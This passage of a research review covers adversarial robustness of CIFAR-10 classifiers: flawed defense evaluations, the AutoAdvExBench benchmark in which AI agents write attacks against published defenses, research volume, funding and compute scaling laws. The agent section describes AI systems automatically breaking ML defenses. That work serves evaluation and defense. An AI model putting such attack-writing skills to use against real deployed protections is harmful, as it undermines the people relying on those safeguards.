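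*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) showed that neither piece of evidence was enough to establish robustness. The defense was less robust than its designers had claimed, and their tests suffered from gradient masking. Gradients can be informative for large changes to an image and still mislead an attack limited to the small changes that the standard test allows. Attacks on ME-Net, an earlier defense, had also produced changes that people could interpret, but its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 turned out to be low.

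### AI agents as attackers

If every new defense needs a handmade attack, the number of experts limits how many defenses anyone can check. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could take over the work. The benchmark contains 75 implementations of defenses, of which 51 are research code from published papers and 24 are simplified versions from a Google course on evaluating robustness. An agent receives a defense's code and 1,000 images, and must write a program that alters the images within the budget. The attack counts as successful if it reduces the classifier's accuracy to less than half its clean accuracy.

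| Agent | Course exercises broken | Research defenses broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The two Claude models did almost equally well on the exercises, which use tidy code, but the newer one broke more than twice as many research defenses. Success on the exercises is therefore a poor predictor of success against research defenses.

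Many of the agents' failures had little to do with robustness. In the early version of the paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model on research code, rewrote 31 of the 51 defenses in a form that an attack could use, and obtained gradients for 22. A one-step attack worked on 13 of them, and PGD on 11. No model in that version broke any of the 16 defenses written for an outdated release of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that the old release didn't have. When an agent obtained obfuscated gradients, it never correctly identified a fix.

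Even a perfect attacker would not score 100% on this benchmark. Mądry and colleagues' network keeps just over half its clean accuracy under AutoAttack, so even that attack would not break it by the benchmark's standard. Earlier papers had already broken some of the defenses, which could have helped the agents, but giving an agent the paper that described the successful attack made little difference.

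These results come from models released by mid-2025. Agents have become much better at programming since then, so 37% is a lower bound on what they can do now. The early version already cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defense. An agent that could reliably break research defenses at such prices would let reviewers check a robustness claim before publication.

### Has evaluation matured?

Reported scores for adversarially trained networks have become dependable. Some networks published before AutoAttack lost more than two points when re-evaluated, including that of Mądry and colleagues (3.00 points) and TRADES (3.35). For later networks, almost all known corrections on the leaderboard are below a tenth of a point, and in most of those cases the designers had themselves run another strong attack alongside AutoAttack.

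The absence of a correction is weaker evidence. For 82 of the 98 robust entries, the best known score equals the AutoAttack score, but in many cases this may only be because nobody has submitted a stronger attack. However, the networks near the top of the leaderboard have attracted the most attention, and most have no component that would disrupt gradients. The rise from 44% to about 74% is therefore unlikely to be wrong by more than a few points.

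Evaluation has improved much less for other kinds of defense. MeanSparse and "Ensemble everything everywhere" appeared in 2024, four years after AutoAttack, and better-adapted attacks overturned their favourable AutoAttack results. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes a "persistent cycle" in which adaptive attacks break newly proposed defenses. It regards adversarial training as robust in practice but notes that this protection doesn't carry over to attacks under a different threat model.

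A good AutoAttack score is therefore nearly conclusive for a network that differs from earlier ones only in its size, data or training. If the network has a new kind of component, a good score is the minimum its designers should show, and its robustness remains uncertain until someone has attacked that component directly.

### The cost of false progress

False scores made real progress hard to see. In 2019, the adversarial interpolation paper reported 68.7% robust accuracy, but the best score from that year that has held up is 59.53%. No network on the leaderboard truly passed 68.7% until 2023, so anyone who believed the false figure would have thought four years of real improvements were behind the state of the art. Croce and Hein wrote in 2020 that so many defenses had failed that nobody could judge a new one without an independent test, and that this made it hard to tell good ideas from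 bad.

Researchers often recommended combining their defenses with adversarial training, but Tramèr and colleagues found that many of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone. They knew of no deployed system that relied on any of the thirteen defenses, so the direct harm was probably small. But the defenses could require a lot of computation. Adversarial training for one version of ME-Net would have taken about ten years on a single processor, and Tramèr and colleagues did not test that version.

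*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* blames much of the field's slow progress on the pursuit of higher benchmark numbers without rigorous testing. It argues that the resulting defenses gave later researchers no solid foundation, and that existing attacks would often have exposed their weaknesses. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, and it leaves out some benefits of the failed defenses. They led researchers to develop better attacks, and AutoAttack came directly out of that work. A few also contained a useful idea, as ME-Net's partly robust classifier shows.

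Many published defenses may never be properly tested. While assembling AutoAdvExBench, Carlini, Rando and colleagues found 211 papers with public code and sufficiently different defenses. They spent up to a few hours trying to run each defense and succeeded with 46. Most of the others failed because of outdated software or missing instructions, so anyone checking those papers' claims would first have to rebuild the defense.

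## How much effort has gone into the problem?

By September 2026, researchers had posted about 16,500 papers on adversarial examples and related attacks. About a dozen of them set a record on the standard CIFAR-10 test. Most of the others dealt with attacks, other kinds of data or other weaknesses of AI systems, so they could not have set one. The computation used to produce a record model has grown about 600-fold since 2017, but it is still small by the standards of the AI industry.

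### Counting the papers

The longest-running count is Nicholas Carlini's list of papers on adversarial examples from the preprint server arXiv. *A reading survey on adversarial machine learning* (2023) describes the list as unfiltered, so a paper's inclusion is not evidence of its quality. The field was small when adversarial training took its modern form. *Wild Patterns* (2017) counted just over 150 papers in the two years to late 2017. In 2019, Carlini put the total at over 1,000 and said it was growing by more than one paper a day. About five years later, in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini put it at over 9,000. The list had 13,697 entries when it stopped in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*.

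A group at Waseda University continues Carlini's list with software trained to recognise the kind of paper he included. The group's version gained 2,806 papers between 15 September 2025 and 1 September 2026, or about eight a day. The software keeps every paper that scores 40% or more for similarity to the original list, so the additions include work on malware detectors, poisoned training data and chatbots.

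The RobustBench home page mentions more than 3,000 papers, about a fifth of Carlini's final total. It gives no date or method for the figure, which is probably old. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *adversarial machine learning* page covers a much wider field. It lists 8,984 articles from 2019 to 2024 with an author in China and puts them at 27% of the total, which implies about 33,000 articles worldwide.

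Carlini and colleagues came closest to counting defenses when they built AutoAdvExBench. They searched 612,495 arXiv papers spanning ten years and found just over 10,000 that might concern adversarial examples. A language model picked out 1,652 of these as possible defenses. They set this filter loosely to avoid missing any, so the true number is probably lower.

### Attacks and defenses

*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) counted 644 attacks and 518 defenses among the works cited in 16 reviews of AI security and privacy. The balance varied by conference. CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, had 4.64 attack papers for every defense paper, while the machine learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR had slightly more defenses than attacks.

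*Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) found the same split in more than 400 papers from six leading venues over three years. Defenses made up about 74% of the papers at machine learning venues and 40% at vision venues. Zhang's ratios for vision are more extreme, perhaps because several of the 16 reviews cover a single type of attack. One of them cites 34 attacks for every defense.

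Zhang argues that incentives favour research on attacks, because an attack paper needs only one success against one model, while a defense has to withstand every attack anyone tries. Companies may also keep their defenses secret, so published papers can understate the work on protection. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues judged in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) that attack research was thriving while the development of defenses had stalled.

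Researchers also have little incentive to check individual defenses. Carlini and colleagues note that researchers don't usually regard breaking one defense as a contribution, so published attack papers tend to break eight to thirteen at once. In the same talk, Carlini claimed to be able to tell within two days whether a defense works, and showed that changing one character in the attack code broke a defense from a top security conference. Its accuracy fell from 92% on clean images to 5% under attack. At two days each, one expert could test all 1,652 possible defenses in about 14 working years, which is little labour for a field that has produced thousands of papers.

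### How many papers could have raised the record?

A paper could raise the record only if it proposed a way to build or train a classifier, met the leaderboard's rules and tested that classifier at a perturbation budget of 8/255. The 98 robust CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench come from 68 works, because many papers contributed several networks. The table counts these works by year of publication and places the 2017 paper by Mądry and colleagues under 2018, the year of its conference. The last column counts only the eight main records from 2017 to 2024.

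| Year | Entries | Separate works | Main records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2019 | 18 | 18 | 2 |
| 2020 | 25 | 21 | 1 |
| 2021 | 23 | 11 | 1 |
| 2022 | 17 | 8 | 0 |
| 2023 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 2024 | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| 2025 to April 2026 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A few other papers may have briefly held first place, including one on adversarial weight perturbation that reached 60.04% in 2020. Counting these, the total is about a dozen.

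The 68 works are less than 1% of the 10,000 papers that Carlini and colleagues found, and the 1,652 possible defenses are about 16%. The share that could have raised the record is between these figures, probably nearer the lower one, since the higher one includes false alarms, detectors and purifiers that the leaderboard doesn't rank. If four out of five serious contenders never entered the leaderboard, there were about 340 contenders, or 3% of the papers. This is a rough guess, but even if the number were twice as high, more than 90% of the papers would be about something else.

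Much of that other work still mattered to the record, because attack papers exposed false scores and AutoAttack made the remaining ones comparable. None of the counts gives a separate figure for theory, which helped explain results but did not directly produce a record.

Paper counts also leave out some of the work that did raise the record. Every main record since 2023 has used synthetic images from generative models that other researchers developed for making pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues tested images from three of these models and used images from the best one to set their record.

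All eight main records used adversarial training, and most of the later ones came from scaling it up. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) trained 320 robust networks to find out which choices matter. In a statistical model of their results, synthetic data, the training loss and network size were the most important. With synthetic data, the choice of loss and weight averaging mattered less, and network size mattered more.

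### The groups behind the records

Universities set the early records, and companies took part in all four from 2020 to 2023.

| Year | Record | Institutions | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues | MIT | University |
| 2019 | TRADES | Carnegie Mellon, UC Berkeley and others | Mainly universities |
| 2019 | Carmon and colleagues | Stanford and UC Berkeley | Universities |
| 2020 | Gowal and colleagues | DeepMind | Company |
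| 2021 | Rebuffi and colleagues | DeepMind | Company |
| 2023 | Wang and colleagues | Wuhan University and Sea AI Lab | University and company |
| 2023 | Peng and colleagues | Georgia Tech and Intel | University and company |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | Government laboratory |

Debenedetti and colleagues also observed that the best models often came from industrial labs with large computing budgets. Yet companies write few of the papers. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory, the ten most active companies had authors on at most 836 articles from 2019 to 2024, about 2.5% of the total. The number of papers is therefore a poor measure of the effort that went into the best models.

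### Public money and contests

The best-known public program was Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. DARPA created it because existing defenses protected only against attacks that their designers had chosen in advance (DARPA, 2019). Intel and Georgia Tech led one of its teams under a four-year, multimillion-dollar contract.

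The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024, the program's final year, and nothing for 2025, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). At that rate, four years would have cost $40 million, though the final year may well have cost less than the others. DARPA says it has put more than $2 billion into its wider AI Next campaign since 2018.

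DefenseScoop was reporting on an online event hosted by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank. There Matt Turek, a DARPA official, said that GARD had built state-of-the-art defenses against noise patterns and physical attacks such as stickers, and that the Pentagon's AI office had received some of the tools. DARPA's *GARD* page lists four products for other researchers:

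- Armory, a testbed for evaluating defenses
- the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library of attacks and defenses
- APRICOT, a set of photographs of physical adversarial patches
- Google's self-study course on evaluating robustness, the source of the exercises in AutoAdvExBench

These are mostly evaluation tools, and none is a robust classifier that could top the leaderboard. GARD also targeted realistic scenarios, so only part of its funding is relevant to the standard CIFAR-10 test. Public money also supported the current record, which Bartoldson and colleagues set under a US Department of Energy contract.

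Google Brain's competition at NeurIPS 2017, one of two contests meant to concentrate effort on defenses, tested teams' defenses against other teams' attacks. Xie and colleagues, who randomly resized and padded the input images, placed second among 107 defense teams. The opposing teams had to write their attacks in advance, and an attack designed for this defense later reduced its accuracy to zero.

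Google Brain sponsored the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples contest, announced in 2018. *A reading survey on adversarial machine learning* quotes its goal as "zero confident classification errors in machine learning models". The contest dropped the standard test's limit on pixel changes, so its results could not add to the record on that test.

### The computing cost of the records

The cost of training a robust network depends on its size, how many images it processes and how much computation each image takes. Debenedetti and colleagues measured 77.6 billion FLOPs (floating-point operations) for one forward pass through a wide ResNet with 266 million weights. That is about 290 per weight, because the network applies each weight at many positions in the image. A training step with ten steps of PGD and the TRADES loss costs as much as 27 forward passes, or about 7,800 FLOPs per weight and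 image. Bartoldson and colleagues use almost the same rule:

FLOPs ≈ 7,822 × N × D,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of images processed, counting repeats. The rule for language models is 6 × N × D, with D in word fragments instead of images.

The table gives rough estimates for five records, based on this reasoning and the networks' sizes and training schedules. The estimates use 17 forward passes per image for Mądry and colleagues' seven-step recipe.

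| Year | Record | Weights | Images processed | Training FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues | 46 million | 10 million | 2 × 10¹⁸ |
| 2019 | TRADES | 46 million | 5 million | 2 × 10¹⁸ |
| 2020 | Gowal and colleagues | 267 million | 20 million | 4 × 10¹⁹ |
| 2023 | Wang and colleagues | 267 million | 100 million | 2 × 10²⁰ |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 365 million | 500 million | 1.4 × 10²¹ |

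The last figure agrees with Bartoldson and colleagues' statement that their record run took over 10²¹ FLOPs. Their whole study took over 10²² FLOPs, so the record run used at most about a seventh of that compute.

These are modest amounts of computation. The record run would take about 40 days on a single modern AI chip at the full theoretical speed that Bartoldson and colleagues assume. Real training is slower, but a well-equipped university could still afford it. Llama 7B, a small language model from 2023, took about 4 × 10²² FLOPs to train, nearly 30 times as much as the record run.

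### Did researchers leave for language models?

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Position* that the field has shifted from image classifiers to large language models. If so, the lack of new records since 2024 may be partly due to fewer researchers trying to set them.

Research on language models has grown. Singh and Gupta's *Security Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* found 410 peer-reviewed papers on the subject for 2021 to 2025, none of them from 2021. The wider field has not shrunk as a result. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory, yearly output on adversarial machine learning rose by 105% in China and 395% in India between 2019 and 2024, but fell by 9% in the United States. The American decline may matter more for the record, since five of the eight papers that set it came from American institutions.

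Little of the current work appears to concern robust image classifiers. Waseda University's software gave 40 papers from August 2026 a score of 90% or higher. Judging by their titles, only about four concern making image classifiers more robust. About eight concern language models or systems that combine language with vision or robot control, and others deal with object detectors, malware or fraud. This selection favours papers that resemble Carlini's older list, so the share on language models is probably higher among the lower-scoring papers.

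The leaderboard also shows a decline, but it began too early for language models to be the main cause. The number of separate works fell from 21 in 2020 to 11 in 2021 and 8 in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022. Part of the fall occurred because the leaderboard grew out of Croce and Hein's 2020 tests of already published models, which raised the counts for the early years. The rising cost of training a competitive network may also have discouraged entrants. Zhang's counts can't be used to date the decline, because reviews take time to cite new work and so understate activity in recent years.

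Gains had already slowed by 2021, when the leaderboard was still attracting many entries, so researchers moving to language models can't have caused that slowdown. The move is more plausible as a partial explanation for slow progress since 2024, when few researchers seem to have been working on the standard test. One group that kept working on it, Wu, Song and colleagues, beat the record in 2025.

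## Could more computing power close the gap?

More computing power would make image classifiers more robust, but two studies found the gains too small to close the gap. Debenedetti and colleagues found that ten times as much training computation raised robust accuracy by little more than one percentage point. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that matching people on the standard CIFAR-10 test would take about 10³⁰ FLOPs, or about 700 million times the computation of the record run, and that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. Bhavya Kailkhura of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent.

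### A power law from 320 networks

Debenedetti and colleagues trained wide ResNets of four sizes, from 36 million to 266 million weights. They varied the training loss, the activation function, the length of training and the number of attack steps, and trained some networks with a million synthetic images and others with none. They then divided the range of training computation into 19 bins, took the most robust network in each bin, and fitted the curve

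accuracy = C × FLOPs^α.

The fit gave C = 50.86 and α = 0.01. C depends on the unit used to count computation and cancels out when comparing two training runs. Ten times the computation multiplies accuracy by 10^0.01, or 1.023, which would lift their best network from 60.14% to about 61.5%. Reaching 90% would take (90/60.14)^(1/0.01), or about 3 × 10¹⁷, times as much computation. Electricity use grew almost in proportion to computation, so gaining those 1.4 points would multiply the power bill by about nine.

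The figure of 3 × 10¹⁷ is far less certain than it looks, because the published exponent is rounded to 0.01 and the unrounded value could be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.015.

| Exponent | Accuracy with a hundredth of the computation | Accuracy with ten times the computation | Extra computation needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 10³⁵ times |
| 0.010 | 57.4% | 61.5% | 3 × 10¹⁷ times |
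| 0.015 | 56.1% | 62.3% | 5 × 10¹¹ times |

The training runs covered a hundredfold range of computation. Over that range the three curves differ by less than three points, which is hard to detect when each bin supplies one network and the networks in different bins also differ in other ways. But the curves' estimates of the computation needed to reach 90% accuracy differ by a factor of more than 10²³. Debenedetti and colleagues did not calculate confidence intervals because repeating every run would have cost too much. The power law also has no upper limit and passes 100% accuracy after 10²² times more computation, so it can't hold that far out.

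Other details of training had larger effects than computation did. In 2021, Gowal and colleagues reported 63.58% robust accuracy for one training recipe. Debenedetti and colleagues rebuilt it, checked the code and settings carefully, and got 59.92%. On their own curve, making up that difference would take nearly 400 times as much computation.

When the study came out, Wang and colleagues had already done better, reaching 70.69% earlier in 2023 with roughly five times the computation of Debenedetti and colleagues' largest runs. The curve gives about 61% for that much computation. The gap was probably due mainly to data, since Wang and colleagues used 50 million synthetic images. Debenedetti and colleagues observed that networks trained with synthetic images gained more from extra computation than networks trained without them. Their exponent therefore describes the gains from extra computation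 when the number of training images hardly grows.

### Separating size, data and image quality

Bartoldson and colleagues also increased the supply of images. They trained wide ResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic images. The images came from three generative models run with different numbers of steps, which gave seven levels of quality, with FIDs from 35.54 (worst) to 1.65 (best). With rare exceptions, each network trained on an image only once, so longer runs used more images.

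For each run they measured the TRADES loss on test images that they had attacked with 40 steps of PGD. They modelled this loss as

L = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. A/N^α is the loss that a larger network would remove, and B′/D^β is the loss that more images would remove. E′ is a floor that remains however large the network and the dataset become. Image quality changes two of the terms:

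B′ = B × (1 + FID)^ζ and E′ = E × (1 + FID)^ε.

The fit gave A = 6.69 and α = 0.24 for the network-size term, B = 9.89, β = 0.23 and ζ = −0.28 for the data term, and E = 0.48 and ε = 0.16 for the floor. Worse images raise the floor on the loss because ε is positive. They also shrink the part of the loss that more images can remove, because ζ is negative, so adding images helps less when the images are poor.

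A straight line converts the loss into accuracy under the PGD attack:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L.

The line fits the training runs closely (R² = 0.98). An example is the calculation for the record network, which had 366 million weights and trained on 500 million images, counting repeats. Its synthetic images came from three generators with FIDs of 1.65, 1.76 and 1.82, and the calculation uses the middle value.

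| Part of the loss | Value | Accuracy it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Network too small | 0.059 | 4.4 points |
| Too few images | 0.074 | 5.6 points |
| Imperfect images, E′ − E | 0.085 | 6.3 points |
| Floor with perfect images, E | 0.480 | Sets the limit of 89.8% |
| Total | 0.698 | Leaves 73.4% |

The network scored 73.71% under AutoAttack. The 40-step PGD attack used to fit the formula usually gives scores about a point higher than AutoAttack, so the network did slightly better than predicted. This is a fair test because the network and its dataset were both larger than any used to fit the formula. Bartoldson and colleagues also left the images from two of the seven quality levels out of the fit, and the formula accurately predicted the losses on those.

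The formula implied that Wang and colleagues had trained too large a network on too few images. Using the same amount of computation for training, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 71.59% with a network of 79 million weights, less than a third as many as Wang and colleagues had used. They also matched the older score with 20% less computation.

The best way to use a larger computing budget depends on image quality. In Bartoldson and colleagues' best runs for each amount of computation, network size grew as FLOPs^0.73 with the worst images and as FLOPs^0.56 with images of FID 1.76. With a hundred times more computation, the network should therefore be 29 times larger if the images are poor, but only 13 times larger if they are good, with most of the remaining computation going to new images.

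### Where 10³⁰ FLOPs comes from

When the compute budget is split optimally between model size and data, the part of the loss that they can remove shrinks as FLOPs^−0.117, so halving it takes about 370 times as much computation. The next table applies the fitted constants to several targets, with training FLOPs calculated as 7,822 × N × D.

| Robust accuracy | Computation with images of FID 1.76 | Computation with perfect images |
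|---|---|---|
| 75% | 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs | 2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs |
| 80% | 10²⁵ FLOPs | 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs |
| 85% | Out of reach | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs |
| 88% | Out of reach | 10²⁸ FLOPs |
| 89% | Out of reach | 10³¹ FLOPs |

Robust accuracy levels off at about 83% when the training images have an FID of 1.76. The estimate of 10³⁰ FLOPs for human-level robustness assumes an unlimited supply of perfect images, with an FID of 0. With that much compute, the formula's published constants give an accuracy of 88.7%, about one percentage point below the formula's limit. Because these accuracies are so close to the limit, lowering the target from 89% to 88% cuts the training compute required by a factor of about a thousand.

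The limit depends on the form of the formula. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted their results in three ways and considered the conclusions similar. The three fits do lead to similar choices for the size of the next network, but their forecasts for much larger budgets differ considerably. The losses below are the fits' predictions for 10²⁵ FLOPs, about 7,000 times the record run, with images of FID 1.76. The accuracies are calculated from the straight line above.

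| Method | Has a floor? | Predicted loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law through the best runs | No | 0.50 | 88% |
| Formula with size, data and quality terms | Yes | 0.61 | 80% |
| Variant in which poor images limit the benefit of data sooner | Yes | 0.63 | 79% |

The power law without a floor reaches 88% with 10²⁵ FLOPs, rather than 10³⁰, and with images that already exist. The variant in the last row, which handles poor images better than the main formula, puts the limit for perfect images at about 87%, so no amount of computation would reach 88%. The formulas with a floor are more believable, since robust accuracy can't exceed 100% and returns have to diminish somewhere. But Bartoldson and colleagues observed no network near the supposed ceiling, where the conversion from loss to accuracy is also an extrapolation.

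### How much hardware is that?

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that 10³⁰ FLOPs would take 25,000 H100s about 3,000 years, or 75 million H100-years. The H100, made by Nvidia, was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that companies had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and that the equivalent of about 16 million were running. All the running chips together would need nearly five years to perform 10³⁰ FLOPs.

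The computing time depends on the precision of the arithmetic. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed TF32, a relatively precise number format. Epoch AI compares chips by their speed in 8-bit arithmetic, and its *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists the H100's peak speed as 1,979 trillion operations a second. At that speed, 10³⁰ operations take 16 million H100-years, or about one year on all the AI chips running at the end of 2025 combined. Neither scaling study tested adversarial training in 8-bit arithmetic, and both conversions assume that the chips always run at their theoretical peak.

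No single company has nearly that much hardware. OpenAI had the largest fleet of the five leading developers in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025. Using the entire fleet, OpenAI would need 43 years in TF32 or nine years in 8-bit arithmetic.

Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports, however, that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If that pace held through 2026, about 40 million H100-equivalents would be running by the end of the year, and a run of 10³⁰ FLOPs would take all of them a little under two years in TF32. Such a run would be 2,000 times larger than the largest training run known to Epoch AI in mid-2026, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs to train the language model Grok 4. The computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate the largest runs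 would reach 10³⁰ FLOPs in just under five more years. They may well take longer, since the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year.

The AI industry could conceivably use 10³⁰ FLOPs some years from now, but that is far too much computation for sorting 32-by-32-pixel images into ten classes. Bartoldson and colleagues call it impractical in this sense.

### Why the two estimates differ

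Debenedetti and colleagues' largest runs took roughly 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs each, and their curve implies that 90% robust accuracy would take about 10³⁷, ten million times Bartoldson and colleagues' estimate of 10³⁰. Most of the disagreement comes from the studies' different assumptions about data. Debenedetti and colleagues extrapolated from networks trained on at most a million synthetic images, while Bartoldson and colleagues assumed an unlimited supply of new, perfect images for their estimate. If the images have an FID of 1.76, Bartoldson and colleagues' formula is the more pessimistic, because under it no amount of compute reaches 90%.

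The studies also extrapolated different quantities. Debenedetti and colleagues fitted accuracy directly, using results no higher than 60%. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the loss, over a wider range of network sizes and datasets, and predicted their own record to within about one percentage point. Their estimate deserves more weight, though mainly for budgets within a few powers of ten of the record run.

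Both support the conclusion that scale alone is not a full solution for image classifiers, and *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) interprets them the same way. However, the evidence comes almost entirely from wide ResNets on CIFAR-10. AdvXL's gain of 11 points on ImageNet came largely from more computation and data, so returns may be better where researchers have scaled up less.

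### What better data or methods would change

According to the formula, perfect images would have raised the record network's robust accuracy to about 78% without a larger network, more training images or more training computation. Gaining the same four and a half percentage points with images of FID 1.76 would take about 160 times the computation.

Perfect quality in the formula means a supply of new images as good as photographs, and CIFAR-10's photographs may not contain enough information to train a generator that can make them. A perfect FID would not be enough, since a generator that merely copied CIFAR-10's training images would have one and add nothing new.

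A more efficient training method would divide the computation needed by a fixed factor. If one needed a thousandth of the computation, 10³⁰ FLOPs would become 10²⁷, still twice the size of Grok 4's training run. A method that changed the exponents or the floor would matter much more, and the formula doesn't rule one out, because its constants describe one family of networks trained in one way. The vision transformer of Wu, Song and colleagues, which is outside that family, scored 74.97% under AutoAttack. The formula gives about 73.1% for a wide ResNet with as many weights and as much training.

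Evidence from ordinary vision models also suggests that the quality of training data matters more than its quantity. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The attacks' average success rate was 3.2 percentage points lower with ten times as much training data and 13.4 points lower with a network ten times larger, although larger networks also tended to have more data. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, was trained on a carefully selected collection of images. Attacks on it succeeded 10.3% of the time, slightly less often than attacks on models trained on about 155 times as much data. These attacks used visible changes such as coloured masks and artistic styles and did not use gradients, so the percentages can't be compared with results on the standard test.

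Developers can also add computation when a model answers instead of when it trains. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that this can make vision-language models, which take pictures and text, considerably more robust even when attackers have access to gradients. The benefit depends on training that lets the model apply its security rules to attacked inputs. Most of the models tested were small, and the paper does not establish how much a CIFAR-10 classifier would gain.

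The forecasts for CIFAR-10 also hold the attack fixed, but a real attacker could use more computing power too. In experiments with language models, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* found that attacks gained more from extra computation than adversarial training did, although this might eventually reverse for very large adversarially trained models. The problem is smaller for the standard image test, where attacks stronger than AutoAttack have barely lowered the scores of recent adversarially trained networks.

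### Images that people misread too

No training run came near 90%, so the runs alone can't show whether the ceiling is real. Bartoldson and colleagues looked for a cause in the test itself. The standard budget is supposed to be too small to change what an image shows. But if an attack within that budget makes a blurry horse look like a dog, even a perfect classifier will answer "dog" and be marked wrong. The researchers call such images invalid.

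They took the 2,629 test images that their record network misclassified under AutoAttack, 632 of which it also misclassified without an attack. Three people chose one of the ten classes for each attacked image and rated their confidence as low or high, then did the same for the unaltered versions. GPT-4, a language model that can read images, served as a fourth rater for the attacked versions.

On average, the three people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly. That was 25% lower than on the unaltered versions, and each person's accuracy fell by at least 21%. GPT-4 labelled 44% of the attacked images correctly.

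Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. A single correct label without high confidence was not enough, because people often guessed right without being sure of what they saw. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, most raters gave the same wrong answer as the network, usually because the attack had added recognisable features of another animal. In the rest, people could not make out a clear object.

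Removing the invalid images leaves 9,273 in the test set. The network classified 7,371 of these correctly under attack, which raises its score to 79.49%.

| | All 10,000 images | 9,273 valid images |
|---|---|---|
| Record network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| People, on average | 90.46% | 96.46% |
| Difference | 16.75 points | 16.97 points |

Invalid images help explain why a perfect score is impossible, but not why networks do worse than people. Removing these images raises both scores by about six points and leaves the difference almost unchanged. Of the valid images that fooled the network, people classified about 83% correctly.

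The human score of 90.46% is close to the formula's limit of 89.8%, and Bartoldson and colleagues treat the match as support for both. That support is weaker than it appears, because the variant formula gives a limit three points lower, and invalid images make up only 7.3% of the test set. If people had made errors only on those images, they would have scored almost 93%. Their remaining errors were on images that other raters could read.

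The study was also small, with only three raters. All of them belonged to the research team, so they knew the dataset and the purpose of the experiment. They worked at home or in the office over several days, without the training that some studies of human accuracy provide. Different raters could easily have produced a different count of invalid images.

Two features of the design probably make people look more robust than they are. Bartoldson and colleagues didn't show people the 7,371 attacked images that the network labeled correctly, and assumed that people would label them all correctly too. The attack also used the network's gradients to fool it. Nobody can compute the gradients of a person's visual system, so the attack could fool the raters only as far as its effects carried over from the network. The network would also have scored much higher against an attack designed for a different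 model. GPT-4 would have scored 85.31% on the full test under the same assumption, but Bartoldson and colleagues warn that this doesn't make it more robust than their network, because the attack wasn't aimed at GPT-4.

They propose removing invalid images from the benchmark or designing attacks that produce only valid ones. Removing a fixed list is easier, but attacks produce different images for different networks. An image that becomes unreadable when the attack targets one network may stay clear when it targets another, so a list drawn up for one record-holding network could be unfair to the next.

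Invalid images may also harm training. Bartoldson and colleagues show a picture of a horse that looked like either a horse or a dog after the ten-step attack used in training. A network that trains on many such pictures learns from labels that no longer fit. Filtering them out might raise the limit on robust accuracy, but nobody has yet shown how much difference it would make.

### How small a change can mislead people?

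Attacks on robust networks can also strongly affect people, who are hardly affected by attacks on ordinary networks. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested this on 119 people recruited online. Each person saw a 224-by-224-pixel photograph for a fifth of a second and chose one of nine animal groups, such as dog, bird or crab. The researchers had altered the photographs by attacking either an ordinary network or one of three adversarially trained ones.

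The researchers limited each change to an ℓ2 norm of at most 30, on a scale where two unrelated photographs typically lie about 130 apart. Random noise of that size doesn't disrupt people's perception, and neither did changes aimed at the ordinary network. When the changes came from an adversarially trained network, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. Attacks could also make people report a chosen animal about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Showing the pictures for up to 0.8 seconds made little difference.

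This supports the idea that invalid images are a general result of attacking robust networks. The evidence comes from far more raters than Bartoldson and colleagues had, and none of the raters were on the research team. An adversarially trained network relies more on features that people also use, so an attack on it has to alter those features. However, people were still harder to fool, and changes had to be about twice as large to disrupt their answers as often as a robust network's.

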